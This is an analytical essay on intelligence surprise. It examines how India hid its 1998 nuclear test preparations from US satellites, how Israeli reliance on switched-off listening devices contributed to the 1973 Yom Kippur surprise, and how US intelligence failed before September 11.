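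Army engineers did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking spot by dawn, so it seemed never to have moved. They covered cables, replaced the native plants on top and shaped piles of sand to look like the local dunes, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state*. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore army fatigues at the site. The preparations stayed secret for about seven weeks, from their start to the first explosion.

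Timing is the best-known part of the story. A week after the first tests, Thomson used public orbital data in *India evaded sypsats?* (1998) to calculate when the five American imaging satellites he knew of had passed over Pokhran. He found gaps of three to seven hours, usually two a day. The May 11 explosion fell inside one, 1.75 hours after the last satellite had passed and 2.5 hours before the next.

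The timing of the explosion doesn't show that India was avoiding the satellites. The long gaps in satellite coverage around the test add up to about ten hours in a day, so an explosion at a random hour would have had roughly a 40% chance of landing in one. India had planned to fire at about nine in the morning but did so at 3:45 in the afternoon. Seismic stations could detect the blast immediately, so India needed to hide only the preparations.

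It is also doubtful that India timed its 1998 nuclear tests to coincide with sandstorms. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reported that George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told lawmakers India had chosen a season when sandstorms were frequent. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives more mundane reasons for the date: the scientists needed 30 days' notice, India's president was abroad until May 10, and the head of the atomic energy commission would have raised suspicion by missing his daughter's wedding on April 27.

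Much of the gap in coverage came from American policy. Thomson's table lists about a dozen satellite passes a day, but according to Geospatial World the satellites photographed Pokhran only every six to 24 hours, because Washington was sure that India planned no nuclear test. Clark suggests that India drew the satellites away by making a routine missile test on its east coast look like a test of a longer-range missile. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral whom Tenet asked to investigate, told reporters he wouldn't give that story much credence.

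The satellites did record the preparations. One photographed bulldozers near the site on May 8, according to Rediff. CBS News, citing the Washington Post, reported that another picked up clear evidence around midnight Washington time, about six hours before the explosion. This fits Thomson's table, which lists an optical satellite crossing Pokhran at 12:25 a.m. According to CBS, nobody saw the pictures until analysts came to work on Monday morning, after the test. Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, says that the one analyst assigned to the site noticed the activity and was waiting for someone to review his findings.

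Jeremiah's full report is still classified, but he summarised it at a press conference in June 1998. He attributed the surprise about equally to American failure and Indian secrecy. American officials had assumed that the BJP would behave like a Western party and quietly drop an awkward campaign promise. He also said that the agencies collected far more imagery than they could read, leaving a lot of it "on the cutting room floor". Ten analysts who went back over the images for about five days found signs that something might have been going on, but similar activity had come and gone at the site through the 1990s. His recommendations included bringing in outside experts to challenge analysts' assumptions and giving analysts more training and better tools.

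Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, adds that expensive collection programmes are easier to justify than the analysts needed to review what they produce. This supports the claim that heavy spending on sensors can weaken warning. The decisive image was taken but not reviewed, because the United States had more pictures than its analysts could look at.

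### Low technology or the sensor side's assumptions?

India offers the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because the United States watched it for signs of a nuclear test in three different periods. The United States missed the 1974 test. A post-mortem published by the National Security Archive (2011) found that policymakers had given India low priority and that there was "no sense of urgency" about finding out whether it would test, so India hardly needed good concealment. In 1995 satellites detected the preparations, although documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that Washington remained unsure whether India's prime minister had approved a test. In 1998 India hid its preparations, and the United States missed the test again.

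The difference between 1995 and 1998 suggests that simple concealment mattered, since India had learned in the meantime what gave it away. But American expectations had changed too. India had prepared tests several times without carrying them out, and the archive's 2006 account suggests this may have helped persuade analysts that it would hold back again. Three cases are too few to separate the two effects, and Jeremiah's even split is a judgement rather than a measurement.

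In the Ardennes, the Allies' own assumptions seem to have contributed more to the surprise than German secrecy did. The Allies had hundreds of reconnaissance flights and a stream of prisoners, and Cole concludes that they had enough information but misinterpreted it. German secrecy still mattered because it kept the evidence weak enough for a wrong explanation to survive. It also made the attack harder to prepare. Pogue says that some senior commanders didn't know their objectives or what support they would have until about a week before the attack. Hamas accepted a similar handicap when it planned the October 7 attack over wired phones and through couriers.

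The opponents differed most in what they knew about the sensors. India had learned from the Americans what their analysts looked for, and Van Riper had spent a career in the force he was fighting. The Germans took much the same precautions without knowing that Ultra existed. An opponent can therefore get past a sensor without knowing it exists, so secrecy doesn't guarantee that a sensor will keep working.

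## Did trust in secret listening devices cause the surprise of 1973?

At 2 p.m. on October 6, 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt attacked Israeli forces across the Suez Canal and Syria attacked them on the Golan Heights. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the 19 days of war that followed. Israel depended on reservists for its defence, and the army wanted 48 hours' notice to call them up, but the country's leaders got a firm warning only about ten hours before the attack.

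Israel had hidden listening devices in Egypt, and several of its leaders believed they would reveal any preparation for war. Uri Bar-Joseph of Haifa University, in *The “Special Means of Collection”* (2013), argues that the devices explain why Israel, despite having plenty of information, put off calling up its reserves until it was too late. Most other accounts put more weight on a fixed belief about Egypt.

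### The conception

Israelis call this belief the conception (*konceptzia*). The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the war, described it as two assumptions: that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack unless Egypt attacked too. In practice, analysts were waiting for Egypt to acquire long-range bombers and Scud missiles.

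The conception grew out of good intelligence, much of it from a human source, Ashraf Marwan. He was the son-in-law of Egypt's former president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, and a close adviser to Nasser's successor, Sadat. According to *The intelligence chief who went fishing in the cold*, Marwan had given the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, excellent information about Egyptian war preparations since 1969. His reports helped convince Israeli analysts that Sadat wouldn't fight without the new weapons.

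That reading was fair until 1972, when Sadat decided on a limited war. His army would seize a strip of the Sinai Desert under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and he would recover the rest through diplomacy, so he no longer needed the bombers. Zvi Zamir, the Mossad's director, later said he had reported the change. Eli Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence (Aman), the only Israeli body that assessed the likelihood of war, denied it.

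Analysts who held to the conception watched for the wrong signs. The Army War College article recounts that Zeira followed reports on Egyptian airfields, looking for preparations for a sweeping bombing campaign, while Egypt was planning a canal crossing. The conception was also out of date. *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* points out that its condition about striking Israel's interior was met in April 1973, when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft reached Egypt.

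### Alarms that came to nothing

In November 1972, Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes the meeting that Prime Minister Golda Meir called on December 1. Zeira put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". Zamir was more worried but also expected only local clashes. Two days later, Meir told her cabinet that a war wasn't logical and shouldn't happen, "but it might". Sadat then backed down, and the ceasefire held.

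The next alarm came in the spring of 1973. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making* describes minutes from April 24 in which Zeira passed on warnings that Egypt and Syria might attack within a month. Many officers in Military Intelligence thought war was likely. In May, Egypt held a large drill, but no attack followed.

Popular accounts say that Israel mobilised at great expense in spring 1973 and was reluctant to do so again. *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* disputes this, citing meeting minutes. It says that the army was preparing for the medium and long term, and that the reserves came in for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The false alarm may therefore have cost less than the popular accounts claim.

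There is better evidence that the spring alarm changed how officers judged the one in October. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports the testimony of Menachem Digli, who headed Military Intelligence's collection department. He told the Agranat Commission that those who opposed using the listening devices in October thought things "were not as bad as they were in May". They were comparing the October build-up with a more alarming one that had ended peacefully.

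### The insurance policy

The listening devices were officially called the "special means of collection", and much about them is still secret. Howard Blum, an American journalist, described them as battery-operated taps on telephone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo. Operators in Israel could switch them on by radio and hear both telephone calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. But the batteries did not last long, and commandos would have had to enter Egypt to replace them. If the Egyptians found the taps, they could remove them or use them to plant false information.

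*The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, the Israel Hayom article that includes Blum's description, reports that in the summer of 1972 Yoel Ben Porat told Meir she could count on timely warning because of the devices. Ben Porat commanded Unit 848, Military Intelligence's signals unit, which later became Unit 8200. The few ministers and officers who knew about the devices called them Israel's insurance policy.

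In May 1973 the policy seemed to work. Listeners heard enough to tell that the Egyptian exercise was only a drill, and senior officials concluded that the listening devices would give at least 48 hours' warning of a war.

The May test was weaker than it looked because it showed only that the devices could help identify a real exercise. Nobody had tested whether they could reveal a planned war. The Egyptians on the tapped lines in May correctly thought they were taking part in an exercise. If Egypt disguised an attack as an exercise and hid the truth from most of its own officers, their calls would sound much the same.

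That summer part of the system malfunctioned, and the Egyptians apparently found some other Israeli equipment. To avoid losing the listening devices too, Military Intelligence used them only intermittently from June, mostly for tests lasting a few hours every few weeks. Only Zeira could order them switched on.

### The last week

On Monday, October 1, Egypt began an exercise called Tahrir 41, which hid its preparations for the attack. The Agranat Commission found that the forces on both fronts were unprecedented in size, but that Military Intelligence explained them as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. Both explanations were plausible, because Egypt exercised there every year and Syria had reason to fear another attack after Israel shot down several of its aircraft in mid-September. According to the Army War College article, Egypt also announced that it was releasing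 20,000 reservists, which suggested that the exercise was ending.

Egypt and Syria encouraged these explanations. According to the BESA Center (2020), an Israeli research institute, an Israeli army investigation after the war found that both countries knew how much weight Israel gave to judging whether the Arabs were deterred. They supplied a glut of false information about how much they feared Israel.

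Ynet's *Aviezer Yaari, IDF general rebuked over Yom Kippur War warning* reports that Yaari, who headed Military Intelligence's Syrian branch, warned that an attack was coming and received a reprimand for contradicting the official assessment. Intelligence officers in the navy and the Northern Command also thought the build-up was preparation for war. They had less access to the most secret sources than Zeira's analysts, which may have helped, because they had to judge mainly by what enemy forces were doing.

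On the night of October 4, Israeli listeners learned that the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Syria. Soviet personnel were leaving Egypt too. Zeira admitted that this was the most serious sign so far, yet on October 5 he told the General Staff that the chance of war was "lower than low".

At 4:45 that afternoon, Military Intelligence received a four-sentence message explaining the evacuation. Syria had told the Soviets that it and Egypt intended to go to war with Israel. Gross (2020), in *Declassified*, reports that Military Intelligence held back this "golden message" for more than ten hours. An officer on duty recalled hearing that the order came from Zeira. Zeira wrote to the commission in March 1974 that he didn't remember delaying the message but might have been hoping for more significant ones, because this one had added nothing to the existing assessment.

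Marwan's warning was also slow to get through. On October 4, he told his handler that Egypt would soon use an exercise to launch a surprise attack. A Mossad official telephoned Zamir late that night, but later testified that Zamir was half asleep and didn't understand, according to the news agency JTA. Zamir met Marwan in London the next evening.

The resulting telegram, translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, said that Egypt and Syria would attack together towards evening on October 6. Marwan put the odds at 99 percent, allowing one percent for the chance that Sadat would change his mind. He added that the Egyptians were surprised Israel hadn't responded to their preparations.

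Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50 a.m. Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War, October 1973* (2023) says the telegram raised the estimate from low probability to near certainty. Israel's leaders then expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came four hours earlier, which further disrupted the army's deployment.

Zeira told the commission that Marwan was a double agent with a history of false alarms about war, while Zamir called him reliable. The telegram supports Zamir. It included accurate details, such as the Egyptian airliners that had flown empty to Benghazi, Libya. It also included Marwan's opinion that Israel might prevent the attack by broadcasting that it knew the plan. A double agent trying to protect the surprise would have had little reason to suggest that.

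### Were the devices on?

Digli testified that two or three times a day from Sunday, September 30, to Thursday, October 4, he asked Zeira to activate the devices, and that Zeira refused each time. Zeira confirmed that he had turned Digli down. He said he would use the devices only when the situation was uncertain, and that for most of the week he had no doubt he was watching an exercise.

This rule was flawed because Zeira would switch on the devices only if he already suspected that his analysts were wrong, yet he described them to the commission as his insurance against such errors. The more he trusted his analysts, the less likely he was to discover a mistake. His worry about losing the devices was more reasonable, since they were hard to replace and the Egyptians had recently found other equipment. According to a former colleague, Digli answered that the devices existed for emergencies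 like this one.

The events from Thursday night on are still disputed. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that ran the devices, says that Zeira allowed only a technical check, which was to be finished before six on Friday morning. About 40 years later, Zeira told Israel Hayom that a technical check takes 15 minutes, and that he had a document from the operator showing that the devices ran for more than nine hours, until 11 a.m. on Friday, and picked up nothing of value. The historian Yigal Kipnis supports Zeira, citing a telegram from Friday afternoon that listed the tapped lines and the few scraps heard on them. Digli testified that he got permission only on Friday night.

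Even by Zeira's account, the devices were off for most of the week, though his superiors thought they were on. When the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked at a meeting on Friday morning whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines, Zeira replied, "Totally quiet." Dayan later told the commission that he had been certain the devices were on. Largely for that reason, he believed Egypt could not plan a war without Israel knowing.

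David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. According to Ben Porat, Elazar said he had asked Zeira twice that week whether all the sources were in use and was told they were. Elazar took the lack of alarming reports from the devices to mean that everything was all right. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, was "completely certain" that the devices were working.

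Dayan, Elazar and Galili all had a motive to say afterwards that somebody had misled them. Ben Porat and Digli, who passed on Elazar's private remarks, also had an interest in blaming Zeira. But Zeira's own testimony supports the main claim. When the commission asked why he hadn't consulted Elazar, he replied that he didn't usually pass responsibility upwards, not that Elazar already knew. He also said that he had not meant the special devices when he answered Dayan.

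Bar-Joseph believes that Zeira deliberately let his superiors keep thinking the devices were on. The conception can explain why Zeira saw no need to use them, but not why he left Elazar and Dayan with a false impression. The Wilson Quarterly (2014), summarising Bar-Joseph's article, calls Zeira's motive a mystery. The historian Adam Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, agrees that the devices were off and that Zeira misled people, but argues that Dayan knew. In Raz's account, Dayan wanted the Arabs to attack first so that Israel could stop them and settle on a new defensive line. This would give Zeira a motive, but it requires Dayan to have lied to the commission, and Raz infers it largely from Dayan's political aims.

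### Would the devices have given warning?

People who worked with the devices disagree about what the devices would have picked up. Uri Naaman, then a young officer in Military Intelligence, says that when they were finally switched on, they confirmed that Egypt was preparing for a real war. Zeira told the commission that they gave no sign of it until the war began. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, thinks they could not have added anything because the unit already had enough evidence.

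Marwan's telegram gives some support to the doubters. On September 25 Sadat chose October 6 as the date of the attack, but he told nobody until October 2, when he told his war minister. Kipnis says that the Egyptians knew Israel was listening, so they used hand-carried paper envelopes to send the final order to switch from exercise to attack. Taps on telephone lines could have missed both the decision and the order. They might still have picked up officers discussing ammunition or bridges in ways that didn't fit a drill, but this is a guess, because the equipment remains largely secret.

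Bar-Joseph's argument doesn't depend on whether the devices could have detected an attack. Elazar and Dayan believed the devices were on and were reassured by the lack of warning from them. They would have lost that reassurance if Zeira had told them the devices were off.

It is harder to say what they would have done then. Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, calls the war a failure of political analysis. He argues that Dayan and Meir expected Sadat to wait for a secret diplomatic process, and that an Israeli election a few weeks away made a war especially unwelcome. If he is right, they might have hesitated to mobilise even had they known the truth about the devices. But Kipnis agrees with part of Bar-Joseph's case. He told Israel Hayom that the people who believed in the insurance policy made the biggest mistake, since no source can guarantee a warning.

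### The Agranat Commission

The government set up the commission in November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its first report, published on April 1, 1974, gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Zeira and his analysts had clung to the conception. Zeira had assured the army, without grounds, that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves. In the last days before the war, his analysts had misjudged numerous warning reports.

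Zeira disputed the second finding. He said he had promised Meir in April 1973 to warn of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, not of their intentions, which the government was also responsible for judging. He had a point about the preparations, because Israel did see the armies massing. But Military Intelligence also gave the government its view of what those armies were for, and that view was wrong.

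The published findings mention the listening devices only indirectly, in a criticism of Zeira's "exaggerated caution" in not taking additional measures that might have revealed important information. Censorship kept the details from the public for decades. According to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*, a version without the sensitive intelligence material opened in 1995, most of the rest in 2006, and individual testimonies after that. This helps explain why the conception became the standard explanation long before historians could study the devices' role.

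The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira, and Zeira's head of research, Arye Shalev. It found that Dayan had acted reasonably on the advice he received, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation on the morning of the war. The Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* records Elazar's protest that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different standards.

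Elazar had a fair complaint, since both men thought the devices were on. But the commission held that the enemy build-up alone should have led him to recommend a partial call-up at the start of the week, whatever he believed about the devices.

The commission also wanted to end Military Intelligence's monopoly on assessing threats. It recommended research staffs in the Mossad and the foreign ministry, stronger research staffs in the army's regional commands, and an intelligence adviser to the prime minister. It also recommended giving analysts a way to challenge the accepted view, which led to a devil's advocate unit. None of these changes would have let Elazar know whether a particular listening device was switched on.

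### Which pathways fit

The 1973 war is unusually good evidence that people can misread a quiet sensor. Dayan, Elazar and Galili all said they drew comfort from the devices, and Dayan tied his judgement about Egypt directly to them. They were relying on silence from equipment that was off, which is a more basic mistake than overestimating a working sensor's detection rate. Only Zeira and a few of his subordinates were in a position to know it was off.

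There is also strong evidence of dependence. The Agranat Commission found that the army, trusting Zeira's assurance, had no properly detailed plan for its regular forces alone to stop an all-out attack on both fronts. Ben Porat's promise to Meir shows that the devices contributed to that trust, but it is unclear how much, because the assurance also drew on Marwan, aerial photographs and ordinary radio intercepts.

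Countermeasures played a smaller part. Egypt was careful with its communications, but its main deception was the exercise, which was aimed at analysts. The army taking part was in plain view, and Israel photographed it.

Displacement fits the case badly, because Israel spent on electronics and still had good human sources, including an agent in Sadat's inner circle. Military Intelligence wasn't overwhelmed with reports either. Analysts read the important ones and explained them away, and somebody ordered the golden message held back. Much of the evidence that Zeira overruled came from intercepts and photographs, so more trust in that part of technical collection would have improved the warning.

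Marwan's record also raises doubt about blaming technology itself. Shlomo Gazit, who took over Military Intelligence after the war, argued that Israel's leaders relied so heavily on Marwan that they didn't accept war was imminent until he explicitly said so. By then they had lost most of the 48 hours they needed. A prized human source can evidently encourage leaders to discount more ordinary evidence, much as a prized listening device can.

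## Was the United States blinded by satellites and intercepts before September 11?

On September 11, 2001, 19 followers of Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The United States had no agent as close to bin Laden as the one Israel had in the Egyptian president's inner circle in 1973. A popular explanation is that after the Cold War the United States kept its satellites and listening stations but neglected its spies. *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), a study of the CIA and the FBI, makes a version of this argument. It says officials warned of terrorism throughout the 1990s but kept favouring electronic surveillance, which suited counting Soviet warheads, over the human sources needed to penetrate terrorist groups.

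Two official investigations examined the classified record. The House and Senate intelligence committees ran the Joint Inquiry in 2002, and the 9/11 Commission, an independent panel, reported in July 2004.

### Did spies lose out to machines?

Official figures only partly support the charge. According to the 9/11 Commission, agencies under the Defense Department accounted for about 80% of American intelligence spending. They include the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the office that runs the spy satellites. But the 80% also covers the armed services' own intelligence staffs and some human collection, so it doesn't measure the share spent on technical collection.

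Human intelligence did shrink in the 1990s. The CIA's Clandestine Service, which recruits and runs agents abroad, began taking cuts in 1992 and closed some overseas facilities. In 1995 only 25 trainees became new officers. Recruits need five to seven years to reach full performance, so that class was only just reaching that level around the time of the attacks. A rebuilding programme began in 1998, too late to produce many experienced officers by 2001.

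The technical side shrank too. Intelligence budgets fell from 1990 to 1996 and then stayed roughly flat until 2000. The Joint Inquiry found that the NSA had lost many of the people who knew how to manage technical programmes through downsizing, and that it had been slow to tackle modern communications technology. Closing one serious gap in the agency's collection would have cost less than $1 million, but in 2002 the project manager was still looking for the money. If the government had simply favoured technical collection over human spies, it would presumably have maintained its technical capabilities better.

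Satellites are the exception, because there is evidence that spending on them displaced staff. Demand for imagery rose sharply after the 1991 Gulf War, and the 9/11 Commission says the cost of planning the next generation of satellites put great pressure on the rest of the intelligence budget. As a result, agencies cut both operators and analysts.

### Sources inside al-Qaeda

The Joint Inquiry found that before September 11 the CIA had no source in al-Qaeda's leadership, although getting one was a priority. It did have many sources of its own outside the leadership. Volunteers came forward after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, and one provided information that helped stop attacks on American interests in Europe. But the CIA's Counterterrorist Center judged most of what volunteers offered to be bogus and suspected that al-Qaeda had sent some of them.

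The committees blamed the shortage of American-recruited sources partly on "excessive reliance on foreign liaison services", meaning friendly countries' intelligence agencies, which ran many sources themselves. This differs from the popular charge of overreliance on satellites and intercepts, because those agencies were passing on reports from human sources. The connection with budgets is indirect. The 9/11 Commission says that as the Clandestine Service shrank, it moved officers from one crisis to the next and relied on foreign services for what it could no longer collect.

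More money might not have put an agent close to bin Laden. Kinship and shared experience of war bound his inner circle together, and its members told few people about major plots. Many of them lived in Afghanistan, where the United States had no official presence. Another possible obstacle was a set of CIA guidelines from 1996 on recruiting people with poor human rights records. None of the Counterterrorist Center officers whom the Joint Inquiry interviewed blamed the guidelines for the lack of a source in the leadership. Officers in the field, however, told a House subcommittee that the cumbersome approval process discouraged them from trying to recruit such people.

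### Unread Arabic

The Joint Inquiry found that the agencies could not keep up with translating the foreign-language material they collected. Before the attacks, FBI staff had not reviewed or translated 35% of the Arabic material the bureau collected under foreign intelligence warrants. The inquiry also put the agencies' readiness in the most important languages before September 11 at only 30%, but that figure is weaker evidence because it came from an NSA official describing the situation in 2002. Readiness was low then partly because the NSA had moved linguists onto terrorism after the attacks, and they were still gaining experience.

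The best-known unread intercepts are two conversations between unknown people abroad, which the NSA recorded on September 10 and translated on September 12. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, testified that the conversations suggested that people with terrorist connections expected something significant on September 11. The agency had also intercepted other suspicious communications since September 8, which it did not report until after the attacks.

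Faster translation would probably not have prevented the attacks. The Joint Inquiry could not establish that any of the intercepted conversations referred to them, and none gave a place or type of attack. Officials had already heard many similarly vague warnings. *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on the summer of 2001, describes a June warning that something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen. Senior counterterrorism officials expected an attack on July 4, but the day passed quietly. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings of terrorist threats.

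Translating the intercepts on the evening of September 10 would have given officials a date, which most of the other warnings lacked, but no target. They would most likely have raised the alert overseas, where they had been expecting an attack all summer. Having more material than they could process was a real problem for the NSA and the FBI, but these intercepts are poor evidence that it caused the surprise.

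### How the CIA lost two hijackers

Intercepts supplied the first lead on two of the men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon. In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials correctly guessed that Khalid and Nawaf might belong to "an operational cadre". The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* explains that the NSA could have found Nawaf's surname, al-Hazmi, in its own database, but NSA staff thought their job was to answer requests, and nobody had requested a search. With his full name, the State Department could have found his US visa, issued in the same city as Khalid's and on almost the same day.

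The CIA did identify Khalid al-Mihdhar. In January 2000 it watched al-Qaeda members gather in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. By the end of the meeting, Zegart writes, the CIA had al-Mihdhar's photograph, full name and passport number, and knew that he held a multiple-entry U.S. visa. It didn't put him on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI about the visa.

The travellers flew on to Bangkok, but officials there were told too late to follow them. Over the next few days the head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit twice told his superiors that the surveillance was continuing, although it had broken down. On January 15 al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi landed in Los Angeles. In March, American officials in Bangkok sent a cable reporting al-Hazmi's flight. Several people in the al-Qaeda unit opened the cable, but none acted on it.

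While the two men were living in California, they had numerous contacts with a longtime FBI informant on terrorism, who denied knowing about the plot. According to the Joint Inquiry, nobody had told the FBI's San Diego office, which handled the informant, that the pair were terrorist suspects, so the office had no reason to ask about them. The FBI had a human source who knew two of the hijackers, but it learned nothing from that source because the CIA hadn't shared what it knew. This suggests that more spies alone would not have been enough.

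Intercepts failed in a similar way. In 2000 the intelligence agencies learned that somebody called "Khaled" had contacted a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. They didn't work out until after the attacks that this was al-Mihdhar, calling from inside the United States. The NSA had the technical means to collect communications between people in America and suspects abroad, and it could have asked a court for permission. But its policy was to leave people in America to the FBI, and the two agencies had no plan for covering what the NSA ignored.

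Al-Mihdhar returned to Yemen in June 2000. That October al-Qaeda bombed the American warship USS Cole there. In January 2001 a source shared by the CIA and the FBI looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and recognised Khallad, a bin Laden aide who had helped direct the bombing. This linked al-Mihdhar to a man behind the attack, but the CIA neither resumed its search for al-Mihdhar nor told the FBI. Language may have contributed, because the FBI agent who attended interviews with the source couldn't understand the source's languages and his CIA colleague usually didn't translate.

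On June 11, 2001, an FBI analyst showed three photographs from Kuala Lumpur to the New York agents investigating the Cole bombing. She had also found the NSA's original reports but believed she couldn't discuss them, because they carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about al-Mihdhar's visa and al-Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles but did not mention them. He later told investigators that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, al-Mihdhar received a new US visa, and he flew to New York on July 4.

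Another FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA, put the story together in late August from old cables that a colleague had asked her to review in her free time. By the 9/11 Commission's account, both men were added to the watchlist on August 24. The FBI's New York office received the request to find al-Mihdhar on August 28, marked "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. After the attacks, the CIA reviewed more than 1,500 reports that it had never given the State Department for the watchlist and found 58 new names in them.

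The 9/11 Commission doubts that watchlisting alone would have stopped the attacks. Neither man was a pilot, and al-Qaeda had adapted when other plotters couldn't get into the country. The Commission thinks that letting them in and following them might have achieved more, if the FBI had been patient. Nobody can know whether either approach would have worked. But the agencies had collected the names, the visa and the flight to Los Angeles through intercepts, surveillance and foreign help, so a shortage of one kind of collection can't explain why they lost the trail.

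### The Phoenix memo and the president's brief

On July 10, 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters that he suspected bin Laden of sending students to the United States for aviation training. He had noticed an unusual number of people of interest to investigators taking such courses in Arizona. He recommended that the FBI list the country's aviation colleges, contact them and discuss his theory with the other intelligence agencies. Headquarters did none of this before September 11. One headquarters specialist forwarded the memo to the Portland office because it might bear on a case there.

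In August, agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking. Nobody at the FBI connected him with the Phoenix memo. The bureau had only one strategic analyst working on al-Qaeda, having moved five others to support individual cases the year before. The Phoenix agent had reached his conclusion from his office's case files and his own knowledge of the suspects. The Joint Inquiry considered his memo the best piece of imaginative analysis it found.

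On August 6, 2001, the CIA gave President George W. Bush an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th item on bin Laden or al-Qaeda in his daily brief that year, and the first about a possible attack in the United States. The CIA based it on clandestine, foreign government and media reports, most of them two or more years old. It mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings and about 70 FBI investigations related to bin Laden. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he took the article as historical and found the 70 investigations heartening.

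Zegart points out that the article left out the Phoenix memo, the Kuala Lumpur meeting and al-Mihdhar's visa. The CIA could have included the meeting and the visa, but not the memo, because the FBI hadn't sent it.

The August 6 article warned the president that bin Laden wanted to attack the United States, but it gave no date, target or plot that he could order anyone to stop. A former US intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, treats it as a correct warning that leaders failed to act on, which is fair but incomplete.

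### Imagination, organisation or missing detail?

The 9/11 Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called imagination the "most important failure", as The Washington Times (2004) reported. This is doubtful if taken literally, because several officials had imagined something close to the attacks. Aviation security analysts considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 but judged it unlikely, because hijackers who died couldn't bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners proposed an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped the idea as too unrealistic.

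After Pearl Harbor, American analysts developed methods for avoiding surprise. They would imagine how an enemy might attack, work out what the preparations would look like, collect intelligence on those signs, and plan defences. The 9/11 Commission found that the agencies had not regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda, except to its work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Applied to aircraft, the methods would have shown that the plotters needed someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet, which would have made flight training a sign to watch for. Top CIA officials received a briefing on Moussaoui in late August, headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warning.

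Zegart blames the agencies' failure to change on their organisation. In her view, their cultures resisted new tasks, they promoted people for staying inside their own agency, and nobody had the power to match resources to priorities. Between 1991 and 2001, unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the agencies. The agencies successfully carried out 35, and 268 led to no action.

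Zegart's explanation fits the al-Mihdhar case well, since the CIA had never routinely watchlisted al-Qaeda members and gave its officers no formal training in doing so. But it has the problem Jervis identified in most studies of intelligence failure, the lack of a success for comparison. She had planned to compare foreign policy agencies that had adapted to the end of the Cold War with ones that hadn't, but officials told her that none had done particularly well. The count of recommendations also can't show which of them, if any, would have exposed the plot.

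Erik Dahl's strategic warning paradox offers a simpler account: broad warnings are common but seldom lead to action. The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and 9/11* describes ample warning of an attack in mid-2001 but no advance knowledge of the plot. When threats were more specific, officials did act, closing the embassy in Yemen and moving the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain. The domestic agencies had only vague warnings and did very little.

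But missing detail can't be the whole explanation, because the agencies might have obtained some of it by following al-Mihdhar or searching Moussaoui's belongings in time. On this evidence, poor organisation helped cause the lack of precise warning that is decisive in Dahl's theory.

### How much the imbalance explains

The last weeks of 1999 offer a rough comparison with the summer of 2001. Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and an alert US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives from Canada, apparently to blow up Los Angeles airport. In those weeks agencies shared information freely, even the FBI, which normally shared almost none. The 9/11 Commission attributes this partly to publicity about the arrests and partly to existing worry about computer failures at the new year. The United States had much the same mix of spies, linguists and satellites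 in both periods, so the mix can't explain why the agencies cooperated better in 1999. This is a single comparison, and the customs agent's alertness was partly luck.

The shortage of human sources still mattered. Someone close to bin Laden or the hijackers might have revealed the method or date of the attack, which no other source did. But such a person would have been hard to recruit, and the handling of the Phoenix memo gives little reason to think that their report would have reached the right people. The imbalance between technical and human collection seems to have been a secondary cause, much less important than the agencies' failure to share and follow up on the information they already had.

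The 9/11 Commission therefore focused its recommendations on reorganisation, including a national counterterrorism centre, a single intelligence director and a network for sharing information. By then the government had responded with more technical collection. Officials told the Joint Inquiry in 2002 that the NSA had increased its operations against al-Qaeda, and the chief of staff of its signals directorate described a "huge budget increase". He worried that his directorate no longer had the experience to plan and buy well. Some of the expansion made sense, because the NSA had done too little against al-Qaeda before the attacks. But extra intercepts would not have put al-Mihdhar on a watchlist, and without more linguists they would have added to the translation backlog.

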